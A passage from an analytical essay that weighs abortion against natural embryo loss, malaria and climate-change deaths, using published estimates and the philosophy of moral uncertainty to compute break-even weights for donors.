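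The only direct evidence on how many embryos die before implantation comes from Boston, where Arthur Hertig and John Rock spent 15 years from 1938 searching for embryos in wombs and fallopian tubes that surgeons had removed. They found 34 embryos in 107 women. Only eight had not yet begun to implant, and four of those were abnormal. Hertig's estimate that 30 percent die before implantation depends on these eight. If three had been abnormal instead of four, the estimate would have been 13 percent. Five would have raised it to 48 percent and implied a fertilisation rate of 111 percent, which is impossible. According to the review *In Vitro Culture of Mammalian Embryos*, this early loss still cannot be measured, and estimates of it are speculative, ranging from 10 to 70 percent.

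Ord's 63 percent matches a 1977 table by the demographer Henri Leridon, whose figures for the first two weeks came from Hertig. A widely cited figure of 78 percent comes from a 1975 article in *The Lancet* that relied on guesses about how often married couples had unprotected sex. Jarvis changed those guesses by a quarter or less and got results from 22 to 92 percent. Berg's upper figure of 89 percent traces back to a study with 11 participants. *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* (Jarvis, Austriaco and Condic, 2020) describes how an English judge, ruling on the morning-after pill in 2002, accepted a high estimate of loss, that little more than a quarter of fertilised eggs reach implantation.

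The annual total follows from the loss rate and the number of births:

**embryos lost = births × loss rate ÷ (1 − loss rate)**

A loss rate of 50 percent means one lost embryo for every birth, or 133 million a year with the number of births Ord assumed. The last column below counts every embryo as a person and adds the 73 million induced abortions and 58 million deaths after birth.

| Loss rate | Embryos lost a year | Induced abortion's share of all deaths |
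|---|---|---|
| 40% (Jarvis, low) | 89 million | 33% |
| 50% | 133 million | 28% |
| 60% (Jarvis, high) | 200 million | 22% |
| 63% (Ord) | 226 million | 20% |

Without natural losses, abortion's share was 56 percent. The totals are somewhat too low because they leave out natural losses among pregnancies that would otherwise have ended in abortion. Moving from the low end of Jarvis's range to the high end more than doubles them. Ord's claim that preventing 5 percent of these deaths would save more lives than curing cancer is true at a loss rate of 63 percent but not at 50 percent. At 50 percent, 5 percent of the 133 million deaths is 6.7 million, which is fewer than Ord's figure of 7.6 million cancer deaths.

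### Embryos that could not have survived

Some pregnancies produce a sac but no identifiable embryo. Blackshaw and Rodger, who defend full status from conception, estimate in *The Problem of Spontaneous Abortion* (2019) that these are about a third of all miscarriages, and so reduce Ord's 226 million deaths to 151 million. Miller doesn't make this deduction in *The Scourges* (2023), because in some of these cases an embryo may have formed and then died. The deduction matters most at the low end of Jarvis's range, where it leaves 59 million deaths, fewer than the 73 million abortions but still about as many as all deaths after birth.

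Perhaps 60 percent of lost embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, which doctors cannot treat. Ord replies that an incurable condition calls for research, and suggests sorting sperm so that fewer such embryos come into existence. Hershenov (2020), in *Do Pro-Lifers Believe What They Claim to Believe?*, answers that sorting sperm saves nobody, because the embryo that would have died never exists and a different, healthy one takes its place. Sorting benefits the parents greatly, but it is not like curing a sick child. The same objection applies to Christopher Register's proposal, in *Should Evangelicals Support IVF?*, to reduce embryo deaths by screening eggs and sperm before fertilisation in the laboratory.

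Hershenov's answer holds for measures taken before conception. Miller extends it to treatment after conception, arguing that an embryo cured of an extra chromosome would be a different individual. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for full moral status, which is that each of us is a living organism from conception. An organism that survives treatment is the same organism afterwards, even if its genes have changed.

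Many lost embryos have normal chromosomes. If 133 million embryos are lost each year and 40 percent of them have normal chromosomes, about 53 million embryos without a chromosomal defect die each year.

### Many causes and few remedies

Miscarriage has many causes, and Miller says that comparing it with abortion is like comparing all natural deaths with homicide. Blackshaw and Rodger therefore divide deaths in the first 20 weeks by cause, using an older estimate of 56 million abortions. At Ord's loss rate, chromosome errors account for 44 percent of these deaths, induced abortion for 27 percent and all other causes for 29 percent. At a loss rate of 50 percent, abortion is the largest cause, at 39 percent, followed by chromosome errors at 37 percent.

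These rankings depend on how finely one divides the causes. Miller splits chromosome errors into separate conditions, and the largest, Turner syndrome, would cause about 20 million deaths. Someone could just as well split abortions by the woman's reason for having one. Dividing the causes is useful only if each needs its own remedy, but one line of research might help with several.

A better reply is that few remedies exist. Blackshaw and Rodger cite an estimate that healthier habits could reduce the risk of late miscarriage by up to a quarter, but most losses happen much earlier. Women would also have to take any treatment for the earliest losses before they knew they were pregnant. Hershenov compares such treatment to a cancer cure that required someone other than the patient to have chemotherapy. Many women who don't want a child would refuse it, and he thinks many opponents of abortion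 would not want to force them.

These difficulties are a good reason not to spend most of a health budget on embryo loss today, but the problem is still large. A remedy that prevented 1 percent of the 133 million annual losses would save 1.33 million embryos a year, more than the number of abortions in the United States. If embryos have full moral status, finding such a remedy should be a major research goal. Miller thinks enough money already goes into this search, citing $2.9 billion for genetics research in 2005 and the fertility business's $25 billion in annual sales. But most genetics research has other aims, and fertility clinics themselves discard embryos, so these sums are weak evidence of how much is spent on preventing embryo deaths.

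### Equal status without equal aid

Several philosophers replied to Ord in the same issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. Robert Card objected that losing a life need not be equally bad at every stage, and Marianne Burda argued that nobody has to prolong life no matter what it takes. Christopher Dodsworth and colleagues argued that embryos can have the same right to life as adults but a weaker claim to aid, since they have less to lose.

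Ord answered that the argument requires only that an embryo's death be "roughly comparable" in badness to an adult's. On Ord's figures, natural loss kills 30 times as many embryos as cancer kills people, so it remains the larger problem unless an embryo's death is less than a thirtieth as bad as a death from cancer. At the low end of Jarvis's range, the threshold is about a twelfth.

Blackshaw and Rodger use McMahan's theory of time-relative interests to conclude that deaths after birth are far worse than the deaths of embryos. This explains why someone who believes embryos have full moral status may still put cancer ahead of natural embryo loss. But the same reasoning applies to aborted embryos, so anyone who uses it can no longer say that abortion does as much harm per death as famine or malaria. They have to base abortion's priority on the wrongness of killing.

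Other defenders point out that in some poor societies half of all infants once died, and nobody concludes that those infants had no moral status. This is a good answer to anyone who infers low status from high mortality, but Ord's argument is about how people should respond to the deaths. When people found ways to save infants, they made saving them a priority.

Hershenov suspects that early embryos do not engage people's imagination. He asks readers to suppose that every miscarriage happened in the ninth month, so that 225 million babies a year were stillborn. He expects that most people would then want far more research, although the victims would be the same individuals, only older. A gradualist would expect that reaction too. The case shows that age affects people's reactions, but not whether age should affect them.

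### Preventing killing before preventing natural death

Opponents of abortion most often reply that abortion kills, while miscarriage is a natural death. Secular Pro-Life (2013) argues that natural deaths never justify intentional ones. That is true, but Ord did not claim otherwise. Another reply is that full moral status forbids harming embryos but doesn't require anyone to save them. Ord answered that this reasoning would also excuse people from saving a drowning child.

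Berg's objection is more precise. Killing may be worse than letting die, but campaigners against abortion are bystanders to both abortion and miscarriage, so if they do nothing, they let people die in either case. Suppose a lifeguard can either stop a man from drowning one swimmer or pull five others out of a current. Many people would save the five.

Blackshaw and Rodger answer with the philosopher Thomas Pogge's point that citizens of a democracy help to maintain its laws and so share responsibility for killings those laws permit, as Americans before 1860 shared responsibility for slavery even if they owned no slaves. This gives voters a reason to care especially about abortion law in their own country, but it gives much less reason to an American donor choosing between a campaign and a hospital in Kenya. Citizens also share responsibility for their government's research budget.

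Miller distinguishes how wrong a killing is from how much the victim loses. A patient killed a day before a natural death loses one day, while an aborted embryo may lose 70 years, some 25,000 times as much. Yet opponents of abortion condemn both killings in similar terms. Miller concludes that killing is wrong mainly because it fails to respect the victim, and that this disrespect is worse when the law approves it. He gives the example of the 39 unarmed black men killed by American police in 2016, whose deaths rightly drew a much stronger reaction than 39 natural deaths would have.

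That is a plausible reason for bystanders, as well as killers, to treat killing as special. States fund police and courts to deal with murder even though disease kills far more people, but they also fund hospitals, so the priority they give to killing is limited. If abortions and natural losses were equally easy to prevent, 73 million abortions would outweigh 133 million natural losses only if preventing a killing counted at least 1.8 times as much as preventing a natural death. With 200 million natural losses, the figure would be 2.7. Neither figure is extreme for someone who believes that abortion is unjust killing, and both would be lower because natural losses are harder to prevent.

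### Accepting the conclusion

Blackshaw and Rodger accept that natural embryo loss is a huge problem. They don't find this absurd, because opponents of abortion already believe that tens of millions of unborn people die each year with little public concern. *Might stopping miscarriages be a very important cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, reverses Ord's argument and asks whether preventing miscarriages could outrank every other cause.

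Anyone who accepts Ord's first premise can consistently reject the second and keep full status. But they can't consistently be 80 percent sure of full status and also 80 percent sure that embryo loss is a minor problem, because if embryos probably have full status, then by that premise their loss probably isn't minor. Ord expected few people to accept that embryo loss is a major problem, and thought that if defenders of full status did, their view would lose much of its power to persuade others. He may be right about persuasion, but many moral views that people now take for granted, such as the wrongness of slavery, once seemed too demanding to be true.

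### Full status, or only the appeal to numbers?

Ord's first premise combines the claim that embryos have full moral status with the assumption that, if they do, a problem's claim on resources depends mainly on how many people it kills. Someone who accepts full moral status can reject that assumption, because few remedies exist and killing may matter more than the number of deaths suggests. The argument therefore does not refute full moral status, but it gives people who find the conclusion incredible a reason to doubt that embryos have it.

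Holding that embryos have full moral status still has consequences. Hershenov accepts that "considerable research re-prioritization" would be justified wherever a treatment could save the same embryo and the mother wanted the treatment. Blackshaw and Rodger want opponents of abortion at least to discuss and publicise natural embryo loss, and concede that if these opponents don't, critics may be right about what they believe.

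The argument is a stronger objection to claims that abortion should take priority because of the number of deaths it causes. Christian Today's headline called abortion the leading cause of death in 2025, but by most of these estimates natural embryo loss causes more deaths, unless each cause of loss is counted separately. The bishops can still argue that abortion takes priority because it attacks life directly. Miller's case to donors is more vulnerable because it counts the years of life lost, and an otherwise healthy embryo loses as many through miscarriage as through abortion. A donor convinced by this reasoning would need to know what it costs to prevent a miscarriage before funding a campaign against abortion.

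## How to weigh abortion when unsure of its moral status

Many people work through the arguments about embryos and fetuses without reaching a settled view. A donor might think Marquis's view has a 5 percent chance of being right and still have to decide where to donate. Philosophers call this degree of confidence a credence.

Catholic theologians argued for centuries about how to act when unsure whether an act is wrong. As Andrew Sepielli explains in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016), rigorists held, roughly, that an act is sinful if it might break a moral rule, while laxists held that it is not sinful if it might not break one. Pope John Paul II took the strict view on abortion in 1995, writing that "the mere probability that a human person is involved" would be enough to justify an absolute ban on killing embryos.

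### Lockhart's argument and Moller's weaker one

The philosopher Ted Lockhart gave the argument a secular form in his book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). He drew on expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when the facts are uncertain, which multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. A homeowner who buys fire insurance reasons this way, paying a small sum to avoid a small chance of a huge loss. Lockhart applied the same method to uncertainty about which moral views are right. Since abortion might be seriously wrong and continuing a pregnancy rarely is, he concluded that in the vast majority of cases not having an abortion is "the reasonable choice of action". He thought people could therefore make this choice without settling much of the philosophical debate about abortion.

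Moller objects that Lockhart considers only moral reasons. A woman who finds the arguments against abortion unconvincing can agree that her moral reasons, though weak, favour continuing the pregnancy, and still think that her non-moral reasons for ending it are much stronger.

Moller defends the weaker claim that moral risk gives a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, against an act. He imagines Frank, the dean of a medical school, choosing between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee accept plan B, but four of them think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Even if the other six members are right about plan A, Frank doesn't seem to care enough about doing wrong. But nobody has to ruin their life to avoid a tiny chance of a trivial wrong, so the strength of the reason must vary. Moller thinks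 it depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, and how much the person would have to give up to avoid it. It also depends on whether the person is responsible for facing the choice, and on whether the alternative might be wrong too.

He concludes that most women have a moral reason to avoid abortion, "probably not a weak one", but he does not say what any of them should decide. The argument also applies to men. If abortion is harder to justify, men must accept greater burdens to avoid causing an unintended pregnancy.

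### Isobel's choice

In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) objects that philosophers have drawn such conclusions too simply. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) work through the case of Isobel, who is 20 weeks pregnant. She thinks her fetus probably has no right to life, but is not sure. She can have an abortion, or she can give birth and put the child up for adoption, which would be a great burden on her.

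The book compares her options by their choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of all the reasons for choosing an option, including reasons of self-interest. An option's expected choiceworthiness is:

**(credence in view 1 × choiceworthiness on view 1) + (credence in view 2 × choiceworthiness on view 2) + …**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that abortion scores −1,000 if the fetus has a right to life and 0 if it does not, while continuing the pregnancy and choosing adoption scores −20 either way.

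| Isobel's credence that the fetus has a right to life | Abortion | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −10 | −20 |
| 2% | −20 | −20 |
| 10% | −100 | −20 |

Adoption is better at any credence above 2 percent. If pregnancy and adoption scored −200 instead, the threshold would be 20 percent, so Isobel has to judge the burden on herself as carefully as the status of the fetus.

She could avoid these sums by following whichever moral theory she finds most probable. But that rule gives different answers depending on how she divides up the theories. Suppose she is considering an abortion at nine weeks, and has a 40 percent credence in full status from conception and 60 percent in status from sentience. The sentience view is the more probable, and it permits the abortion. Now suppose she splits that view into two versions, one dating sentience to 24 weeks and the other to 28, and gives each 30 percent.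 Full status becomes the most probable theory, although nothing relevant to an abortion at nine weeks has changed. She could instead choose the act most likely to be permissible, which avoids this problem but ignores how serious the possible wrong is.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Someone might be unsure whether it is wrong to kill a chicken without knowing whether their doubt is about the chicken's experiences or about what gives a being moral status. It would be odd if they had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

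### Views on which an abortion could be required

Moller thinks nearly all the moral risk lies in having an abortion, because there is little reason to think abortion might be morally required, except in unusual cases. MacAskill and colleagues disagree, because several views count in favor of abortion. Some people believe that the world is already overpopulated, or that each extra person does too much damage to the environment and to animals. Anti-natalists hold that the bad in life outweighs the good, so having a child is almost always wrong. Other views count against abortion because they hold that bringing a happy person into existence is good.

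Isobel's time and money could also help other people. The book cites a 2016 estimate that about $3,200 could do as much good as saving a life in a poor country. A view that permits abortion but demands large sacrifices for strangers might require Isobel to end the pregnancy and use what she saves to help them. This matters only if she would give the money away, and few people would. Still, she cannot treat continuing the pregnancy as free of moral risk. To apply the formula properly, she needs a credence in each of these views, not just in the claim that a fetus has a right to life.

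### From one pregnancy to 73 million

A donor can use the same method to compare whole problems. Suppose the donor has a 5 percent credence that each abortion is as bad as a child's death, and otherwise thinks it involves no loss. With 73 million abortions a year, the expected loss is:

**73 million × 0.05 = 3.65 million child deaths**

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. Even if all were children, the expected loss from abortion would be six times as large. The two losses are equal at a credence of about 0.8 percent (600,000 ÷ 73 million), or 2 percent with Miller's minimum of 30 million abortions.

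To rank malaria as the larger problem by this calculation, the donor would have to be more than 99 percent sure that abortion is not as bad as a child's death. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, gives reasons to doubt that anyone should be so sure about a disputed moral question. Thoughtful people disagree, and past societies were confident about practices that now seem repugnant. People also tend to be overconfident. When psychologists ask them for a range they are 90 percent sure contains some date or quantity, the right answer falls outside it far more than 10 percent of the time. Opponents of abortion should be less confident for the same reasons, but this affects the calculation less, because abortion still comes out far ahead if their credence drops from 99 to 80 percent.

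Credence in less extreme views also adds to the total. One of the gradualist rules described earlier gave the average American abortion a weight of 0.031. If abortions elsewhere happen at similar stages, a 25 percent credence in that rule alone adds about 566,000 expected deaths, nearly as many as malaria causes.

Whether the donor should fund a campaign against abortion still depends on its cost. If another charity can save a child for $5,000, as in the earlier example, a 5 percent credence makes preventing an abortion worth at most $250.

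### What the sum leaves out

The calculation also assumes that preventing an abortion wrongs nobody. That is reasonable for contraception, or for money that helps a woman continue a pregnancy she wants, but not for a ban. Suppose a legislator has a 5 percent credence that each abortion is as bad as a child's death, and a 95 percent credence that abortion harms nobody and that forcing a woman to give birth gravely wrongs her. A ban then does more expected harm than good if that wrong is more than 1/19 as bad as a child's death (0.05 ÷ 0.95). If the credences were 50 percent each, the wrong would have to be worse than a child's death for the ban to do more expected harm than good.

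Moller makes a similar point without numbers. A woman deciding about her own pregnancy may have reason to accept a burden to avoid a moral risk, but a legislator who bans abortion imposes that burden on other people, which is deeply wrong if abortion is permissible. A person can therefore use the argument from risk when deciding about their own pregnancy or donation and still vote against a ban.

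Even a small credence in anti-natalism would reduce the total. If the donor gives a 1 percent chance to the view that each birth is as bad as a child's death, 73 million abortions would prevent the equivalent of 730,000 deaths in expectation, which offsets a fifth of the 3.65 million.

The same reasoning makes other problems look larger. If 133 million embryos die naturally each year, a 5 percent credence that each death is as bad as a child's gives an expected loss equivalent to 6.65 million child deaths, well above the figure for abortion. The donor might reasonably have a lower credence for embryos that die in the first days, when even some opponents of abortion doubt that an individual exists. People also kill 70 billion chickens each year, and a 5 percent credence that each death is a thousandth as bad as a child's gives an expected loss equivalent to 3.5 million child deaths. A donor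 who accepts the argument about abortion but never considers chickens or miscarriages is applying it selectively.

This reasoning also risks what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a very improbable view dominates a decision because so much would be at stake if it were true. A one in a thousand credence that every abortion is as bad as 50 child deaths produces the same 3.65 million as the donor's original 5 percent. Many people would accept the argument from risk at 5 percent but not at one in a thousand. MacAskill and colleagues set this problem aside when they discuss Isobel, so they give no rule there for when a credence is too low to count.

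### Why the theories may share no scale

To add up scores from different moral theories, the donor needs a common unit. Each theory's scores only show how the options compare under that theory. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the theory's ranking of the options the same, but it makes the theory count ten times as much in the sum.

Harman (2015) illustrates the difficulty in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* with a case in which someone could push one person in front of a train to stop it from hitting five others. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much total welfare they produce, say that pushing is required. Kantians say it is wrong. Neither theory determines whether letting five people die is as bad on the utilitarian view as killing one is on the Kantian view.

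MacAskill and colleagues show that the choice of scale for comparing moral views can reverse a conclusion. Suppose common opinion gives an animal's welfare a ten-thousandth of the weight of a human's, while a rival view gives them equal weight. The rival view could be that animals matter far more than people thought, or that humans matter far less. Only someone who gives some credence to the first version risks doing something terrible by eating meat.

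The abortion calculation depends on a similar choice. Suppose the donor has a 95 percent credence that an abortion is a thousandth as bad as a child's death, and a 5 percent credence that the two are equally bad. On the second view, an abortion could be as bad as a child's death is on the first view, or a child's death could be only as bad as an abortion is on the first view. In the table, one unit is how bad a child's death is on the first view.

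| How the 5 percent view makes them equal | Expected loss per child's death | Expected loss per abortion | 600,000 malaria deaths | 73 million abortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It raises the abortion to 1 | 1 | 0.051 | 600,000 | 3.72 million |
| It lowers the child's death to 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 570,000 | 73,000 |

Abortion is about six times as large a problem as malaria on the first scale, but malaria is about eight times as large on the second. The credence at which the two problems are equal is 0.7 percent on the first scale and 88 percent on the second.

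The first scale fits the views the donor is unsure about. George and Marquis think a child's death is as bad as everyone supposes, and that the death of an embryo or fetus is comparable. The second scale fits someone who doubts that any human death matters much, which few opponents of abortion do. The reversal is therefore a weak objection to the donor's sum, but the problem of scale is harder to dismiss when the theories have less in common. Someone who believes that direct killing is forbidden, whatever its results, may not accept any number for how bad it is.

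MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling theories that have no common unit so that each theory's scores for the available options have the same variance. This keeps a theory from dominating just because more is at stake under it. Suppose a donor can save one child, prevent ten abortions or do nothing, and is unsure whether an abortion counts as much as a child's death or not at all. If a child's death is the common unit, preventing the abortions is better whenever the donor's credence that abortion counts as much exceeds 10 percent. With equal variance, the threshold is about 51 percent. A 5 percent credence would hardly ever be enough to put abortion first under this method.

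### The objection that moral uncertainty is irrelevant

Some philosophers reject the whole approach. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) compares two women. Carla is baking a cake and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, but it might contain arsenic. Agnes is 12 weeks pregnant and fairly sure that abortion is permissible. Weatherson stipulates that both are right. He thinks that Carla still acts wrongly if she uses the bottle, because she risks poisoning people, but that Agnes does nothing wrong by having an abortion, because she knows what she is doing and it is in fact permissible.

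He first argues against the rule that it is wrong to do something that might be wrong when another option is certainly permissible. If Agnes accepts the rule and is certain that she may continue the pregnancy, even a slight doubt about abortion makes it wrong, so she can no longer believe that it is probably permissible. Nobody who accepts the rule could then be slightly unsure about abortion, which is absurd. This argument against the rule is convincing, but it doesn't apply to expected choiceworthiness, which ranks options for someone who does not know whether they are wrong and does not imply that a risky act is wrong.

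Weatherson's second argument is about motives. Agnes does not believe that the fetus's interests give her a reason to continue the pregnancy. Weatherson thinks that if she continues it anyway, she must be acting only out of a wish to be moral, not out of concern for the fetus. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, he calls this moral fetishism and thinks good people care directly about others.

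Sepielli replies that people can care about something in proportion to the chance that it matters. A shopper may drive to a store that is probably closed, because it might be open. Agnes could likewise give some weight to the fetus itself. Sepielli also doubts that a bad motive would make the act wrong.

Harman gives the example of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive. He is 90 percent sure that he should, but a conservative speaker has convinced him there is a 10 percent chance that teaching a woman to drive is seriously wrong. If the wrong is serious enough, weighing the risks would lead Bob to refuse. Harman thinks he obviously should teach her, and that she could justly resent him if he refused. More generally, she argues that if people's moral beliefs determined what they ought to do, anyone who acted on a false moral view they were certain of would be blameless, which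 she denies. She thinks that what people ought to do depends on which moral view is true and on what they believe about non-moral facts. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, adds that some facts about the world can't be known by anyone, whereas moral truths are accessible in principle, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse.

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, answers that the relevant probability is how likely a moral view is to be true, not how confident Bob feels. He puts the probability that women should not drive at about zero, so Bob has no good reason to refuse. Sepielli also argues that people who want to do right but don't know what is right can only try their best. Telling them to act on the true moral view does not help, since they don't know which view that is.

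The reply deals with Bob, but it makes the donor's task harder because the donor must now justify being 5 percent sure that abortion is as bad as a child's death, not just feel that sure. People who disagree about abortion will also disagree about whether 5 percent is reasonable. The donor can also be unsure whether expected choiceworthiness is the right method, and then unsure how to handle that doubt. Sepielli (2018) counts this possible regress among the most serious worries about the approach.

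If Weatherson and Harman are right, no one should act on the figure of 3.65 million. The loss is 73 million deaths, none, or something in between, depending on which moral view is true. Their objection does not apply to uncertainty about facts. Harman agrees that a police officer should not practise shooting if there is a 10 percent chance that a cleaner is behind the target. So even if Harman is right, someone who is certain that only sentience matters, but unsure whether a fetus can feel at 18 weeks, has to allow for the possibility that it can.

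## Abortion and climate change compared in numbers

A donor comparing abortion with malaria can start from deaths that have already happened. Most deaths from climate change are in the future, so every estimate of them depends on forecasts of emissions, population and wealth, and on which causes of death the researchers could model.

### How many people climate change will kill

The most quoted figure for deaths from climate change is 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from WHO's *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change on selected causes* (2014). The researchers ran a medium-high emissions scenario through three climate models and compared the results with a future that has the same population and economy but the climate of 1961 to 1990. They projected 95,000 extra deaths in 2030 from childhood undernutrition, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea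 and 38,000 from heat among elderly people, so most of the victims would be children. For the 2050s, they projected more than 100,000 heat deaths a year but fewer deaths from undernutrition and diarrhoea, because WHO expects far fewer children to die of any cause by then.

The total leaves out war, migration, economic damage, river floods, water shortages and any abrupt climate change. WHO's fact sheet *Climate change* (2023) repeats the figure and calls it conservative.

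*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) adds deaths from heat and cold to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. On the model's baseline path, the world is 4.1 °C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation, and 83 million extra people die between 2020 and 2100. If countries stop emitting by 2050, warming reaches 2.4 °C and the number of extra deaths falls to 9 million. The difference is this large because annual deaths rise much faster than temperature, from about 100,000 below 2 °C of warming to more than four million at 4 °C.

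Bressler counts only deaths from heat and cold. The estimate leaves out deaths from infectious disease, war, hunger and floods, and the lives that cleaner air would save if countries burned less fuel. Even for heat and cold, it is very uncertain. At the low end of Bressler's range, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide prevents deaths, which could happen if milder winters saved more people than hotter summers killed.

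The newest projection, *Adaptation Roadmap* (Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone, 2026), assumes about 3 °C of warming by 2100, which is roughly where current policies lead. It projects about 391,000 extra deaths a year in poorer countries by 2050 and 39,000 in richer ones. The Climate Impact Lab, which produced the report, gives the total as about 430,000. This figure subtracts the deaths that milder winters prevent and assumes that people who grow richer will buy protection such as air conditioning. Without that income growth, the number of deaths would be about seven times as high. But the report also gives a world average of 1.4 extra deaths per 100,000 people. In a population of nine to ten billion, that is about 130,000 deaths a year, which is hard to reconcile with 430,000.

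*1.1.5 Heat-related mortality* (Killick, 2026), a page of the Lancet Countdown, a regular assessment of climate and health, estimates that there were 710,000 heat deaths in 2023 and attributes 71.5 percent of them to climate change. That comes to about 508,000 deaths. This figure may be too high because the method assumes that people have not adapted to heat over time. It also does not subtract the deaths that milder winters prevented. Headlines can lead readers to confuse deaths caused by climate change with all heat deaths. The figure in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Annual heat-related deaths surge to 546 000 in the last decade* is the average for 2012 to 2021, and it includes deaths that would have happened without warming.

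### The break-even weight

These estimates can be set against abortion by asking how much a fetal death would have to count for the two losses to be equal:

**break-even weight = climate deaths ÷ abortions in the same period**

Abortion is the larger loss if a fetal death counts for more than this fraction of a climate death; otherwise, climate change is. The calculation is valid only if deliberate and unintended deaths can be weighed on the same scale.

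At 73 million a year, there would be 5.84 billion abortions in the 80 years that Bressler's estimate covers. The 83 million climate deaths are 1.4 percent of that. (Using only the last 75 years of the century gives 5.5 billion abortions and a break-even weight of 1.5 percent.)

| Climate deaths | Abortions | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| 83 million by 2100, at 4.1 °C (Bressler) | 5.84 billion worldwide | 1.4% |
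| 83 million by 2100, at 4.1 °C | 2.4 billion worldwide, using Miller's minimum | 3.5% |
| 9 million by 2100, at 2.4 °C (Bressler) | 5.84 billion worldwide | 0.15% |
| 250,000 a year, 2030–2050 (WHO) | 73 million a year worldwide | 0.34% |
| 430,000 a year by 2050 (Climate Impact Lab) | 73 million a year worldwide | 0.59% |
| 508,000 in 2023 (Lancet Countdown) | 73 million a year worldwide | 0.70% |
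| 83 million by 2100, at 4.1 °C | 90 million, United States only | 92% |

In every row, abortion is the larger loss for someone who gives an embryo full moral status, and climate change is for someone who gives it none. Better data could change the ranking only for people who give it partial status. The gradualist whose rule gave the average American abortion a weight of 0.031 would rank abortion first at 73 million abortions a year, but would narrowly rank climate change first at Miller's figure of 30 million. Someone who concludes from the burning clinic case that an embryo counts for less than a thousandth of a child would rank climate change first in every row.

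The last row compares American abortions with climate deaths worldwide, as McElroy did. His claim would be true on Bressler's high path at the rate he cited, 750,000 a year.

It would be fairer to compare American abortions with the deaths that American emissions cause. According to Bressler, every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 leads to one extra death by 2100 if the world stays on the high path. The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes a year, so one year's emissions would cause roughly 1.13 million deaths, almost exactly the number of abortions in 2025. On the 2.4 °C path, they would cause about 540,000. An American who gives embryos full moral status could therefore find the two harms about equal on the high path, although Bressler's figure is uncertain enough that either harm could be larger.

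### Life-years and catastrophes

Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the break-even weight most for estimates based on heat, because heat kills mainly older people. If each of the 83 million people who die in Bressler's estimate loses ten years, and each aborted embryo or fetus loses the 86 years that health planners assign to a newborn, climate deaths account for 830 million lost years and abortions for about 500 billion. Climate change would then be the larger loss only if a year lost to abortion counted for less than 0.17 percent of a year lost to heat.

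The same change makes little difference to WHO's estimate. If the elderly victims lose ten years each and everyone else loses 80, the average for 2030 is 69 years. The break-even weight falls from 0.34 to about 0.27 percent.

None of the estimates includes a collapse of civilisation or a war that warming helps to start. Even a small chance of such a disaster could greatly raise the expected death toll. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people adds 80 million expected deaths, which would nearly double Bressler's high figure. But for someone who gives a fetal death a weight of 0.1, climate change would have to cause 584 million expected deaths to be the larger loss. Reaching that total would take about a 6 percent chance of such a catastrophe on top of Bressler's high figure. For someone who gives a fetal death full weight, the total would have to be 5.84 billion.

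### What laws and money do to the number of abortions

American state bans since 2022 have tested how laws affect the number of abortions. *Abortion Rates Continue to Climb as Telehealth Reshapes Post-Dobbs America* (Ms. Magazine, 2026) reports figures from #WeCount, a project that collects counts from clinicians. The monthly average rose 18 percent, from 79,560 abortions in the second half of 2022 to 93,900 in 2025, although more than a dozen states had bans.

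Other counts of abortions in 2025 are close to the Guttmacher Institute's. #WeCount recorded 1,126,760, up 1.6 percent from 2024, according to ZENIT News (2026). *Abortions Killed 1,129,000 Babies in America in 2025* (Steupert, 2026), written for the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, reports nearly the same number.

Pills sent by post account for much of the rise. Clinicians provided more than 300,000 abortions in 2025 after remote consultations, according to the Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026). By December, clinicians were providing nearly 15,000 a month under shield laws, which some states use to protect those who prescribe pills to patients in states with bans. Fierce Healthcare's *Fewer patients traveled for abortions in 2025 as telehealth care increased* reports a fall in the number of women travelling for an abortion.

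The national total of abortions has risen, but it might have risen further without bans, so births are better evidence of whether bans prevent abortions. Births in 14 states were 22,000 above trend, which suggests that bans did prevent abortions, but that number equals only about 2 percent of the abortions in a single year. The bans may prevent fewer now that pills are easier to get by post.

Funding contraception could also reduce the number of abortions, though people disagree about how much. In the EA Forum discussion of Ariel Simnegar's post *A Case for Voluntary Abortion Reduction* (2022), one reader expected little effect because just over 10 percent of women worldwide had an unmet need for contraception in 2010, and only about 8 percent of those women lacked access to it. Others cited the same studies, replying that one in four sexually active women in developing countries who want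 to avoid pregnancy have an unmet need for modern methods. Seven in ten of the women with an unmet need gave reasons, such as fear of side effects, that a more suitable method could address. The reply is stronger because a programme can offer advice and a choice of methods as well as supplies, but it does not establish how many abortions a given sum would prevent.

Support for parents appeals to many people on both sides of the abortion debate, but universal payments are an expensive way to reduce abortions because most of the money goes to people who would have had the child anyway. If the United States paid $5,000 for each of its roughly 3.6 million births a year, and abortions fell by 1 percent, or 11,260, the payments would cost $18 billion, or about $1.6 million for each abortion prevented. Families would still benefit, but a donor who only wanted to prevent abortions would do better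 to pay for rent or childcare for women who want to continue a pregnancy but cannot afford to.

### What a tonne of carbon does

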